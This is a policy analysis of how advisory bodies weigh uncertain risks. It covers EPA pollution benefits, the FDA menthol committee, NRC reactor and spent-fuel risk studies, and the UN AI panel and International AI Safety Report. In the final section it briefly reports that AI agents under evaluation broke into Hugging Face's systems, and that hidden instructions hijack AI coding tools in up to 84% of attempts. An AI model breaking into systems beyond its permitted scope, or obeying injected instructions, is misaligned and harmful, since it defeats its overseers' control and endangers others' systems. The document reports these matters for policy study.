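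EPA argued in an economic analysis published with the rule that its past figures gave "a false sense of precision", particularly now that the air is cleaner and the remaining effects are harder to measure. It promised to resume once it had enough confidence in its models. Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026) quotes a spokesperson's reply to critics: "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering". Zeldin also wrote that EPA would still consider lives saved when it sets limits, according to ABC News (2026).

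Economists at Resources for the Future answer that EPA has reported ranges and sensitivity tests for decades, and that several scientific panels reviewed its methods. When the National Academies asked in 2002 for a better account of uncertainty, EPA and the White House budget office questioned experts about how strongly particles affect death rates, and dozens of later analyses used the results. The institute also notes that the turbine analysis has only six lines on the uncertainty in costs, which EPA still reports in dollars. This unequal treatment is the weakest point in the agency's case, because uncertainty is a reason to publish a wide range for both costs and benefits.

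Business groups have a better objection, which Jeff Holmstead, a lawyer at the firm Bracewell (2026), described to the New York Times. Equipment that removes mercury also removes particles, and EPA has justified its mercury rules largely by this incidental reduction in particles. If particles are the real problem, a rule aimed directly at them might be cheaper. That is a reason to consider other rules, but not to discount the health benefits of the mercury rules, because people who avoid a heart attack benefit just as much whichever pollutant the rule was aimed at.

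EPA is also considering whether to count any benefit from cleaning air that already meets the national limit. If it decides not to, CASAC's advice on the limit would also affect which benefits count. For example, if a rule lowered fine particles in a city from 11 to 10 micrograms per cubic meter, the improvement would count under a limit of 9 but not under a limit of 12. The limit was never meant to mark the point where harm stops, and EPA's 2024 rule cites evidence of harm below it.

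For now, the dispute over potency does not affect the total, because a cost-benefit analysis that assigns no monetary value to deaths gives the same result whether the estimated deaths per microgram are halved or doubled. Opponents of air rules have usually had to attack the estimate or the people who made it, but they need to do neither if the analysis leaves out the value of those deaths.

### The menthol report

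Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009. The same law banned most flavours in cigarettes but exempted menthol. Menthol cigarettes then made up more than a quarter of the American market, and most Black smokers chose them. Congress told the agency to set up the Tobacco Products Scientific Advisory Committee, which had a year to report on menthol.

The committee has nine voting members, mostly doctors and scientists. Three nonvoting members represent tobacco manufacturers and growers. No voting member may take money from a tobacco company while serving or in the 18 months before. The law has no matching rule about payments from companies that sell stop-smoking drugs or from lawyers who sue cigarette makers.

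In March 2011 the committee concluded that removing menthol cigarettes from the market would benefit public health. It argued that menthol makes smoke easier to inhale, so more young people take up smoking and fewer smokers quit. It did not find that menthol cigarettes are more toxic than ordinary ones. To estimate menthol's effect on public health, it used a computer model to compare the United States as it was with one in which menthol cigarettes did not exist.

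| Extra harm with menthol on sale | By 2020 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| People who start smoking | 2.3 million | 9 million |
| Early deaths | 17,000 | 327,000 |

Deaths grow much faster than the number of new smokers because cigarettes usually take decades to kill. The estimate depends heavily on how many people would otherwise have started on non-menthol cigarettes, which nobody could observe directly. The industry's representatives disputed the conclusion and submitted their own report, which found no scientific reason to treat menthol differently.

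Lorillard, which made the leading menthol brand, and R.J. Reynolds had sued three weeks before the committee reported. They objected to three voting members who had been paid to testify against tobacco companies and to advise makers of stop-smoking products. They argued that a report against menthol would help those members as witnesses and help their clients sell more nicotine patches. The FDA had examined these ties and decided that none disqualified the members.

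In July 2014 Judge Richard Leon ruled for the companies. He found that the FDA had been wrong to dismiss the conflicts, ordered it to reconstitute the committee and barred it from using the report. The D.C. Circuit threw out that decision in January 2016, holding that the companies lacked standing to sue because they had not shown an actual or imminent injury. The FDA did not have to follow the report, and any ban would first need a separate rule that the companies could challenge. The court did not decide whether the members had improper conflicts.

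The report's lack of legal force therefore protected it. A nonbinding finding is hard to challenge in court because nobody can yet show that it has harmed them.

In a separate review, FDA scientists also concluded in 2013 that menthol cigarettes probably pose a greater risk to public health than ordinary ones, for much the same reasons. The agency proposed a ban in 2022, citing later modelling in which a ban would prevent between 324,000 and 654,000 deaths over 40 years. It sent a final rule to the White House in October 2023. The Biden administration postponed a decision in April 2024, saying it needed more time after an enormous public response. Some civil rights groups wanted the ban, while others feared it would lead to more police stops of Black smokers. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in January 2025, though neither administration said the death estimates were wrong.

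### Whose money counts as a conflict

Federal law forbids most advisers from working on a matter that directly affects their own finances, though agencies can grant waivers. Disputes are harder to resolve when an adviser's income comes from one side of a regulatory debate but the matter doesn't directly affect their finances.

Consultants and company scientists know how plants operate. If no committee hears from them, they will raise their objections later in court, where judges are less able to assess them. But their clients nearly always benefit from the same answer. A steelmaker, for example, has no reason to pay for research that might show particles are more harmful than anyone thought. The tobacco law lets industry representatives speak but not vote, so the committee can still use their knowledge with most of the risk removed.

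Pruitt applied similar reasoning to academics. He said that members of three EPA committees had received $77 million in agency grants over three years, and that people who depend on EPA cannot advise it independently. This argument has some merit. Researchers whose field exists because a pollutant is considered dangerous have a stake in that view, and some will end up judging their own studies, as the economists did in the IPCC's 1995 chapter on climate damage.

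But a grant pays for research without specifying the result, and EPA's own preferences change with each president, so it is hard to see what a grant-holder would say to please the agency. Pruitt's rule also exempted state and local agencies that received EPA money. The rule removed many of the field's most active researchers from advisory committees, and CASAC soon reported that it lacked expertise. Federal courts struck the rule down in 2020 because EPA had not properly explained why its existing ethics rules were inadequate.

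Paid witnesses against an industry are closer to consultants than to grant-holders, because lawyers choose them for their views and stop calling them if those views change. In their defence, any court would want to hear from the leading researchers on nicotine addiction, and excluding all of them would leave a less knowledgeable committee. Their fees also don't depend on the verdict, but the same is true of most industry consultants. Anyone who would disqualify Cox for working for oil companies but accept a witness paid to testify against Reynolds needs a good reason, as does anyone who would do the reverse.

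Under the most defensible rule, a member would have a conflict of interest if whoever pays them stood to gain from a particular answer to the committee's question. By that rule, an EPA grant is a weak conflict, while a job with a company that must meet the limit is a strong one. Testimony against cigarette makers falls in between, and is a stronger conflict when the lawsuits involve menthol. Members with strong conflicts could still present evidence and answer questions, but not vote.

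### What changes when the members change

The two reviews of fine particles in 2019 were close to an experiment, because both groups had the same drafts and the same studies in the same months. One group split, while the other agreed on 8 to 10. New evidence cannot explain the difference. Expertise could explain it as easily as bias, since the dismissed group had many more specialists. Its members had also chosen to attend a protest meeting of sorts, which probably drew people with firm views.

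The reversal between 2019 and 2022 is weaker evidence, because new studies had appeared. Two people served on both committees. In 2019 one of them favoured keeping 12, but later agreed that it was inadequate. This suggests that the new studies contributed to the change, though the five new members may also have influenced that person.

Larger studies exist for the FDA's drug committees, which vote on whether to recommend medicines. Peter Lurie and colleagues examined 221 meetings in a 2006 article in JAMA, a medical journal, and found that excluding members with financial conflicts would have made the votes less favourable to the drugs but would not have reversed the majority at any meeting. "Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees" (Genevieve Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed about 15 years of votes. Members with ties only to the company whose drug was under review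 had a 63% chance of voting for it, against 52% for members with no ties. Members with ties to several competing companies showed no such difference. A gap of 11 points matters only when a committee is divided. Neither study could rule out that companies hire people who already like their products.

The gap is much wider when an industry pays for the whole review. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998), in "Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions", collected 106 reviews. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. Only 10 of the other 75 did. These authors wrote alone or in small groups that nobody had chosen for balance, so the figures show how far conclusions can diverge when no co-author is likely to object.

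## Reactor accident probabilities in US nuclear regulation

The FDA's menthol committee could start from records of how many people smoke and how many die from smoking. Severe reactor accidents are too rare to provide comparable records, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, relies on calculated probabilities. It has used them to decide whether plants must pay for a safety measure. This is the closest precedent for using a probability of AI catastrophe in a regulator's cost-benefit analysis.

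### Multiplying small failures

Engineers calculate the probability of an accident from smaller failures that they can count. They begin with a fault, such as a power cut, and ask in turn whether each safety system would work. They draw the possible answers as a branching diagram called an event tree. For each branch, they draw a second diagram, a fault tree, to trace the failure back to the pumps, valves and human errors that could cause it.

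Take a plant with invented figures. It loses outside power once in ten years. Two diesel generators should then start up to run the cooling pumps, and each fails 1 time in 100. A steam-driven pump, the last resort, fails 1 time in 20. The core melts only if all three fail:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0000005 a year, or once in 2 million years

This calculation assumes that the generators fail independently, but a single flood, bad fuel delivery or maintenance mistake can disable both. Suppose that when one generator fails, the other also fails 1 time in 10.

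| After outside power fails | Independent generators | Generators with shared causes of failure |
|---|---|---|
| At least one generator starts | About once in 10 years | About once in 10 years |
| Both fail, but the pump works | Once in 105,000 years | Once in 10,500 years |
| Both fail and so does the pump | Once in 2 million years | Once in 200,000 years |

The core melt becomes ten times as likely, even though each machine is as reliable as before. Engineers have good records of single failures but few of joint ones, so the probability of joint failure is often both the most important number and the one they know least about.

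Omitting a scenario can distort the estimate even more. If a flood that disables the generators and the pump together occurs once in 50,000 years, it alone adds 40 times the original estimate. An analyst who doesn't think of the flood in effect assigns it a probability of zero. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami disabled the electrical systems that cooled the reactors, and three cores melted.

### Damage estimates without a probability

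The first official American study of a reactor disaster, in 1957, estimated the damage without calculating its probability. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, found that an accident could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and destroy $7 billion of property. Experts' guesses at the probability ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor per year. That year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited what companies would have to pay after an accident.

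Reactors soon grew larger, and in 1964 and 1965 the AEC worked on an update in which the worst case rose to 45,000 deaths and $17 billion of damage. It never published the result. Congress extended the liability law in 1965. The papers became public only in 1973, after a freedom of information request.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had a scientific excuse for withholding the worst-case figures, which assumed terrible weather and a reactor with no containment building, but it could have published them with that explanation. Withholding them protected the nuclear programme while Congress was deciding who would bear the cost of an accident.

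### The Reactor Safety Study

A credible low probability would make such figures much less alarming. According to the NRC's chairman, Hendrie (1979), the AEC told Congress in 1972 that it had begun a study to inform its advice on the future of the liability law. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the study. The NRC, which had taken over the AEC's regulatory duties, published the final Reactor Safety Study, also known as WASH-1400, in October 1975. Two months later Congress extended the law again.

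The study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Most melts would kill few people or none, so the estimated chances of death were much lower. According to the NRC's press release, someone living near a plant had a one in five billion chance each year of dying in a reactor accident. In the executive summary, the study's team estimated that 100 reactors together had about a one in a million chance per year of killing 1,000 people or more, about the same as meteorites.

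The meteorite comparison counted prompt deaths and left out cancers that would appear years later. It also presented a calculated probability alongside other hazards as though both were equally well known. Even before the controversy grew, EPA had worried about misuse. According to an NRC record of talks with other agencies, EPA advised keeping tight control of how people used the study.

Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee responsible for nuclear regulation, wrote to the NRC expressing misgivings, particularly about the summary. In 1977 the NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. The panel was harder to dismiss than one drawn from either side because it included both Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist critical of the industry's safety claims, and Walter Loewenstein of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which electricity companies fund.

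The Lewis group reported in September 1978. It called the study a substantial advance on earlier attempts and considered event trees the best available tool where data were adequate. But it found the error bounds "greatly understated" because of sparse data, poor understanding of failures with a common cause, and questionable statistics. It could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. It also found that the study's staff had evaded or ignored some sound criticism of the draft.

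The Lewis review's harshest judgment concerned the report's executive summary. Lewis told the NRC that the summary had been written as a public statement that reactors were safe, and that it did not summarise the report. As with the IPCC, the short text that most people would read was the part most exposed to politics, but here the sponsoring agency's own team wrote it, so no outsider had to apply pressure.

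In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the summary and declared the study's estimate of overall risk unreliable. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, a television programme broadcast days later, called this a psychological boost for opponents of nuclear power. The NRC was acting against the wishes of the Carter administration, which was then trying to speed up the approval of new plants.

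The industry's researchers disagreed about the direction of the error, arguing in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the study had more probably overstated the risk than understated it, and that any understatement would be by a factor of less than four.

On 28 March, ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and about half the core melted, though little radiation escaped. American power reactors had by then run for about 500 reactor-years. At the estimated rate of one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a melt in that time was about 2.5%. A single accident cannot refute the estimate, but it makes a higher one more plausible. The body of the study had nevertheless identified small leaks and operators' mistakes as important sources of risk, and Three Mile Island involved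 both.

### Ranking weak points and setting goals

The NRC continued to use the method after rejecting the study's estimate of overall risk. Instructions issued with the January 1979 statement allowed staff to use risk estimates to compare designs or accident sequences, but not to make the study's probabilities the principal basis for any regulatory decision.

Risk comparisons can remain valid despite many errors that make the total estimate wrong. If one valve accounts for a third of a plant's estimated risk, replacing it is probably worthwhile whether a core melt is expected once in 10,000 years or once in 100,000. But a comparison is reliable only when an error affects both options about equally, and an analysis that omits flooding may understate the risk of one design more than that of another.

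The inputs also improved as plant operators accumulated records of how often pumps and generators failed. In 1988 the NRC asked operators to search every plant for weak points, and two years later it published detailed risk studies of five plants. Published methods let outsiders repeat a calculation and find the step they disputed, which readers of the 1975 study had struggled to do.

Someone still had to decide how much risk was acceptable. In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals, two of which it expressed as numbers. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Staff Evaluation and Recommendation for Japan Lessons-Learned Tier 3 Issue* (2013), a letter from the NRC's panel of outside experts, sets them out:

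- For people within a mile of a plant, an accident should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death. That is 5 in 10 million per year.
- For people living near a plant, its operation should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying from cancer. By recent figures that is 1.84 in a million per year.

The goals moved a value judgment out of the risk calculation and into a public policy that people could debate openly. They also committed the NRC to measuring the risk to an individual living near a reactor. That choice would matter a great deal for accidents whose main effect is to force people from their homes.

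### The case for emptier pools

Reactor operators put used fuel in deep pools of water to cool. They expected to send it away for reprocessing, but large-scale reprocessing never happened in the United States, so they fitted denser racks. Some pools now hold about five times as much fuel as their designers intended. If a pool drained, recently used fuel could catch fire and spread radioactive caesium over a wide area.

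After Fukushima, the NRC's staff considered requiring plants to move all spent fuel older than five years into air-cooled dry casks. The agency's rules generally allow a new requirement for existing plants only if it would improve safety substantially and the improvement would justify the cost, so the staff tested the proposal against both criteria.

The first test used the safety goals. The staff estimated that a pool fire would add 1.5 in 100 million per year to a nearby resident's risk of fatal cancer, less than 1% of the goal. A result this low would normally have ended the analysis.

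The result is so low partly because the model assumes that people leave. In the staff's study of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, a fire in a full pool would displace 4.1 million people if emergency cooling failed. Removing the older fuel would reduce that number by 98%, to 81,000, but would reduce the cancer risk to an individual within ten miles, given a release, by only about half. Nearly all the benefit is therefore in reduced displacement, which the safety goals do not count.

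The staff went on to a cost-benefit analysis anyway, to give the commissioners more information:

expected benefit = yearly chance of a release × loss avoided per release × years, discounted to present value

The NRC's *Correction Notice* (2013), which fixed several tables in the analysis, gives probabilities for 31 pools that sit high above the ground at older reactors.

| Starting event | Events per million years | Chance that the pool leaks | Chance that air cannot cool the fuel | Releases per million years |
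|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large earthquake | 16.5 | 10% | 8% | 0.13 |
| Very large earthquake | 4.9 | 100% | 100% | 4.9 |
| Other causes | | | | 0.44 |
| Total | | | | 5.5 |

About 90% of the total comes from the second row, where the staff set two unknown probabilities to 100% out of caution, so the total is less precise than it looks. Their low estimate used 50% and 30% instead, which cuts that row to 0.7.

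*Chairman Macfarlane's Comments on COMSECY-13-0030* put the loss avoided at about $100 billion per fire. With a 5.5 in a million chance of a fire each year, the expected benefit is roughly $550,000 a year. Over about 25 years, the period that the NRC's tables imply, that comes to $6.4 million when discounted at 7% a year. The NRC staff estimated the benefit at $7 million per pool, against a cost of $52 million.

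Expected benefits would equal costs if there were about 45 releases per million years, eight times the staff's estimate. For the other types of pool, benefits ranged from $4.6 million to $7.3 million and costs from $17 million to $51 million.

*NRC Decides Against Expedited Transfer of SNF to Dry Casks* (Dillon, 2014) reports that the commissioners voted 4–1 against the requirement. Allison Macfarlane, a geologist who chaired the NRC, dissented. She agreed to drop the five-year plan, which she doubted plants could carry out, but wanted the staff to study slower transfers and other ways of storing the fuel. She pointed out that seismologists had failed to foresee the 2011 earthquake in Japan, and argued that a low calculated probability should not settle a question with such large consequences. Commissioner Kristine Svinicki replied that the staff had deliberately skewed their assumptions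 towards regulation and still found no case for it.

### How the inputs changed the answer

Critics accepted the formula but disputed its inputs. The NRC expresses the health benefit in person-rem, a unit of total radiation dose. If ten people each receive a tenth of a rem, their doses add up to one person-rem.

| Input | NRC's main calculation | Critics' alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Area counted | Within 50 miles of the plant | Everywhere affected |
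| Value of avoiding one person-rem | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| Time to clean contaminated land | Up to one year | At least four years |
| Contamination that forces people to move | About three times the critics' level | The level used after Chernobyl and Fukushima |
| Sabotage | Left out | Included |

The National Academies' *Expedited Transfer of Spent Fuel from Pools to Dry Casks* (2016) reports, using the NRC's figures, that the first two changes alone raise the average benefit from about 13% of the cost to about 80%. The higher dollar value followed EPA's updated value of a statistical life. The NRC completed a reassessment of its $2,000 figure in September 2016, more than two years after the vote.

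von Hippel and Schoeppner (2017), in *Economic Losses From a Fire in a Dense-Packed U.S. Spent Fuel Pool*, counted distant losses, used the stricter contamination level and allowed four years for the clean-up. The loss avoided rose to about $2 trillion. With the NRC's own release frequency for the elevated pools, that gives a benefit of about $127 million per pool, more than twice the cost. The accident is no more likely than before. The rule passes because more of the damage counts.

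But this result still relies on one NRC assumption that strongly favours the rule. The staff assumed that emergency cooling would never work in a full pool but would work 95% of the time in a thinned one. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards called the difference unjustified, because the pumps and hoses do not depend on how much fuel the pool holds. If cooling worked 95% of the time in both, the benefit would fall by about 95%, and even a $2 trillion fire would justify spending only about $7 million per pool.

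The 95% figure is also doubtful. In the Peach Bottom study, the staff estimated that operators facing a moderate leak would certainly fail to restore cooling at two stages of the fuel cycle, and could easily fail at a third. An earthquake that damaged several reactors at once would make their task harder. The choice between $7 million and $127 million therefore depends heavily on whether a crew can get hoses running after a disaster, and there is little data on that.

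### The charge of regulatory capture

The dispute became public in May 2017, when Lyman, Schoeppner and von Hippel argued in *Nuclear safety regulation in the post-Fukushima era*, published in *Science*, that the NRC had relied on unrealistic inputs and ignored the social effects of contaminated land. In Princeton University's *U.S. Nuclear Regulators Greatly Underestimate Potential for Nuclear Disaster* (2017), von Hippel said the industry had pressed the NRC, directly and through Congress, to "low-ball" the consequences because higher costs might close plants.

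The industry certainly had a motive, since EPRI estimated that faster transfer would cost $3.5 billion to $3.9 billion nationwide. But von Hippel's statement does not identify a particular meeting, letter or changed number. The 50-mile limit and the $2,000 figure came from guidance the NRC wrote years before Fukushima. Staff who follow old guidance may produce a poor estimate without anyone pressuring them, and these staff also chose several assumptions that helped the case for the rule. The criticism of the inputs is stronger than the claim about why the NRC used them.

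The National Academies supported much of the criticism. Their committee called the NRC's work a valuable technical contribution, but of limited use for judging the risk of storing fuel. It especially criticized the NRC for leaving out sabotage. The staff had reasoned that existing security rules dealt with the threat, yet elsewhere in the analysis they assumed that plants' legally required cooling equipment would fail. The committee wanted a new assessment that covered sabotage, the risks of dry casks and the distress of people forced from their homes. Von Hippel had served on the committee, so its support for the Science article was not fully independent.

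The NRC stood by its conclusions. In a statement printed in *Spent Fuel Pools Protect The Public. Don’t Believe Skeptics*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, NRC spokesman Scott Burnell said the staff had followed approved methods and had judged the safety benefit "before considering potential costs". This effectively answers complaints about dollar values, since the proposal had already failed the safety-benefit test. It does not address the main objection, that this test could hardly account for a disaster that uproots millions of people. The National Academies traced this problem to the origin of the safety goals, which the NRC developed after Three Mile Island, an accident with only a small release.

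The staff's analysis found that eight cooler fuel assemblies around each hot one absorb more heat than four if the water is lost. In one calculation, the usual pattern led to a fire after 40 hours that released 42% of the caesium, while the eight-assembly pattern released nothing in the first 72 hours. A plant could act on this comparison without accepting any particular estimate of earthquake probability, and rearranging fuel costs far less than buying casks. *Staff Requirements* (Bavol, 2014) records that when the commissioners closed the matter in May 2014, they told staff to inform plants of the possible benefit.

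### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

Congress had already been pushing the NRC to use risk assessment more. A 2019 law required it to write a licensing framework for advanced reactors that draws on such methods, and a 2024 law required it to regulate without unnecessarily limiting nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission", which went much further. It called for a wholesale revision of the agency's rules, with final versions due by November 2026, and an 18-month limit for deciding on applications for new reactors.

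The president told the NRC to adopt thresholds, backed by data where possible, that focus safety assessments on credible and realistic risks. These thresholds could improve analyses like the one on spent fuel, in which staff combined so many cautious assumptions that nobody could tell how cautious the result was. They could also exclude the scenarios that cause the most trouble, such as a rare flood or a new kind of sabotage, because there is little data on them. Before 2011, many engineers would not have called three core meltdowns at one site a realistic risk.

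The order also covers radiation limits. The NRC assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, with no harmless level, and requires plants to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. Trump told the agency to reconsider both the assumption and the requirement, and to consider fixed limits instead. Reopening the question is reasonable because the science at low doses is uncertain, as it is for ethylene oxide and formaldehyde. But in 2021 the NRC rejected petitions to abandon this model, and Trump called it flawed in the same order that asked for the review.

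Changing the model of harm from low radiation doses would affect cost-benefit analysis even if every accident probability stayed the same. Most of the dose in the spent-fuel calculation goes to people who return to lightly contaminated land and receive small amounts for years. Avoiding public doses accounts for $1.6 million of the $7 million benefit at the elevated pools. That value rises to $20.7 million when the calculation uses $4,000 per person-rem and has no 50-mile limit. If the NRC decided that small doses were harmless, most of that value would disappear. A looser limit for returning home would also reduce property losses, because fewer people would have to leave.

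The president's order also directs the NRC to reduce the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which checks the agency's numbers, to the minimum staff and functions the law requires. In 2013 the committee found that the NRC's staff had modelled the pools' stainless steel lining with the properties of weaker carbon steel, an error that made leaks look more likely than they were. A smaller committee will have less time to find such errors, including those that make a reactor look safer than it is.

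## AI assessment panels and the pressure they face now

The NRC's staff calculate the chance of a reactor accident. No AI regulator is known to calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe, so an official figure would most likely come from one of the expert bodies that governments have set up since 2023. The two main ones are the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the group that writes the International AI Safety Report. Both have warned of catastrophe, but neither has given a probability. Governments and researchers have already disputed whether the UN panel should exist, who should sit on it and whether it is independent, even though its findings are not binding.

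### Forty experts, and no vote on their text

The UN General Assembly created the panel by consensus in August 2025. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the panel summarises existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts once a year, and can add shorter briefs on particular topics. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and cannot cover military uses. The secretary-general proposes the 40 members and the Assembly appoints them for three years, with no more than two from the same country or organisation.

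More than 2,600 people applied for the panel's 40 seats. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, and the secretary-general also had to consider governments' nominations and balance the list by region and gender. The members come from 37 countries. They elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

Governments do not approve the panel's text. They can comment on its work in the General Assembly up to twice a year, but the resolution does not provide for a vote on a report or its summary. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel states that its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested an advisory council that could amend the report's language by a two-thirds majority and would approve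 the final version, but the Assembly adopted no such arrangement.

Negotiators disagreed over how much influence governments should have on the panel. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, recalls that developing countries, whose bloc he represented, wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration, and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any such link. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they passed a vague resolution that leaves the panel's members to write their own rules for choosing evidence, reviewing drafts and settling disagreements.

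At a United Nations press briefing in July 2026, Bengio cited the IPCC as a reason for keeping governments out of the UN AI panel's scientific work. People who had seen the political wrangling over IPCC summaries had advised the panel to separate science from policy. This separation removes the stage at which governments deleted the Berlin figures. Crippa and Bayer could count whose requests succeeded at the IPCC because governments' written comments are public, but the UN panel's process leaves no such record, so nobody can yet do a similar study of it.

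### What the July 2026 report says about catastrophe

The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting. According to Ressa, the members wrote it in about a month and a half. In the executive summary, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warns that AI's capabilities are improving faster than the methods for managing its risks, and that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It describes several ways this could happen, including novices using AI for cyberattacks or biotechnology, and highly autonomous systems that people cannot control. It gives no probability, range or level of confidence for any of them, though it does give numbers for other subjects.

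| Subject | How the panel describes it |
|---|---|
| American productivity growth | Median forecast of about 1.2% a year by 2030, or 1.9% to 2.0% if AI advances rapidly |
| Hidden instructions that hijack AI coding tools | Succeed in up to 84% of attempts |
| Losing control of AI agents | The risk "grows significantly" as agents gain autonomy |
| Pandemics that people cause deliberately with AI's help | The extent of the risk is "poorly understood" |
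| Catastrophe in general | "May" result |

"May" is compatible with any probability above zero. The IPCC assigns numbers to such words, so "very likely" means a chance of at least 90%, but the UN panel has no comparable scale. Bengio's statement for the launch, in a United Nations press release (2026), that science "cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm also gives no probability. Nobody could guarantee that a spent-fuel pool would never cause such harm either, but the NRC's decision depended on whether it expected 5 releases per million years or 45.

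The panel evidently does not object to expert forecasts in principle, since its productivity figures come from a survey of economists, AI researchers, policy specialists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record). It could have reported surveys about catastrophe in the same way. Because its job is to summarise existing research, this is the most likely way for it to produce a figure. It has not explained why it left these surveys out. The members may have run out of time, thought the surveys too weak or failed to agree on how to present them.

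Any figure from the panel would also be incomplete, because its mandate excludes military AI. The panel interprets this exclusion as covering chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military. An official who treated the panel's number as the total chance of catastrophe would be assigning military causes a probability of zero, the same mistake a reactor analyst makes by leaving out floods.

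The panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus, but the report contains no dissenting notes. According to a disclaimer, the content is a "broad consensus" and no member need endorse every point. Ressa called it "the minimum we all agree on" and said the most contested findings had taken the most negotiation. These accounts do not quite match, and neither shows how far apart the members are. In a hypothetical case where ten members put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the other thirty put it at 0.1%, the average would be about 5%, the same as if all forty had agreed on 5%. An official would want to know which group had signed a sentence saying that catastrophe "may" happen, since either could sign it.

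In places the members went beyond description. They wrote that AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) are a change that "demands action", and that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems". Both statements are recommendations on any ordinary reading, and although they are mild, someone could quote them to accuse the panel of exceeding its mandate.

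In September the panel issued its first brief, on an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the findings. The panel defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably steer, limit or stop an AI system that acts by itself. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not take the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

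Estimating a probability requires a definition of the event, and this one is too broad. It could cover both a runaway program that engineers shut down after a day and a permanent loss of control over systems that run a country's infrastructure. Those events would have very different probabilities and costs. Anyone who wanted a probability for a cost-benefit analysis would first have to say how much damage counts as a catastrophe.

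### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at a 2023 summit in Bletchley Park, England, asked for a regular scientific report on advanced AI, which Bengio has chaired from the start. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, which Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) published in February. The British government commissioned it and provides the secretariat through its AI Security Institute, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

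Governments are more involved in this report than in the UN panel's. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated someone to an advisory panel that comments on it. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that these advisers gave "technical feedback only" and that the experts writing it had full discretion over the content. A government can therefore object to a sentence, but it cannot block it as it could at the IPCC.

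China nominated an adviser, which does not amount to endorsing the findings. The United States supported the first edition but declined to back the second, as Bengio confirmed. The report does not need governments' consensus, so it was still published, but without the support of the country where most of the leading developers are based.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out procedures that call for an open process, subject to government confidentiality and security classification. That exception could prevent readers from checking a catastrophe estimate, because some of the best evidence on whether AI helps people make weapons or attack computer networks is likely to be secret.

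The Safety Report has been more open about disagreement than the UN panel. Its first edition, from January 2025, said some experts thought a loss of control was implausible, others thought it was likely, and a third group gave it a modest chance but took it seriously because the harm would be so great. This shows the spread of opinion, but an official could not use it in a calculation because it includes no numbers.

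The two bodies are not independent. Bengio leads both, and the UN panel cites the Safety Report for several important claims, including that outsiders can verify little about developers' safety tests. If both bodies published similar figures for the risk of catastrophe, their agreement would be weaker confirmation than it looked. Damage to Bengio's reputation could also hurt both.

### Objections to the panel's existence and members

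In February 2026, the United States demanded a recorded vote on the General Assembly's appointment of the UN panel's members. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Lauren Lovelace, the American representative, called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence", according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). She said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

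The panel had not yet written anything, so the objection cannot have been to its evidence. Lovelace also urged the UN not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition, which is a concern about what the panel's work might lead to. The statement therefore fits the definition of pressure, aimed at the panel's existence. It is somewhat misdirected, because the panel cannot regulate anything. Six months earlier, the United States had let the panel's founding resolution pass without a vote, at a meeting where it forced a vote on another text, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

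Lovelace's complaint about the "non-transparent way" the UN chose the members is fairer. The criteria were public, but ones such as "outstanding expertise" left the UN a lot of discretion with 65 applicants for each seat.

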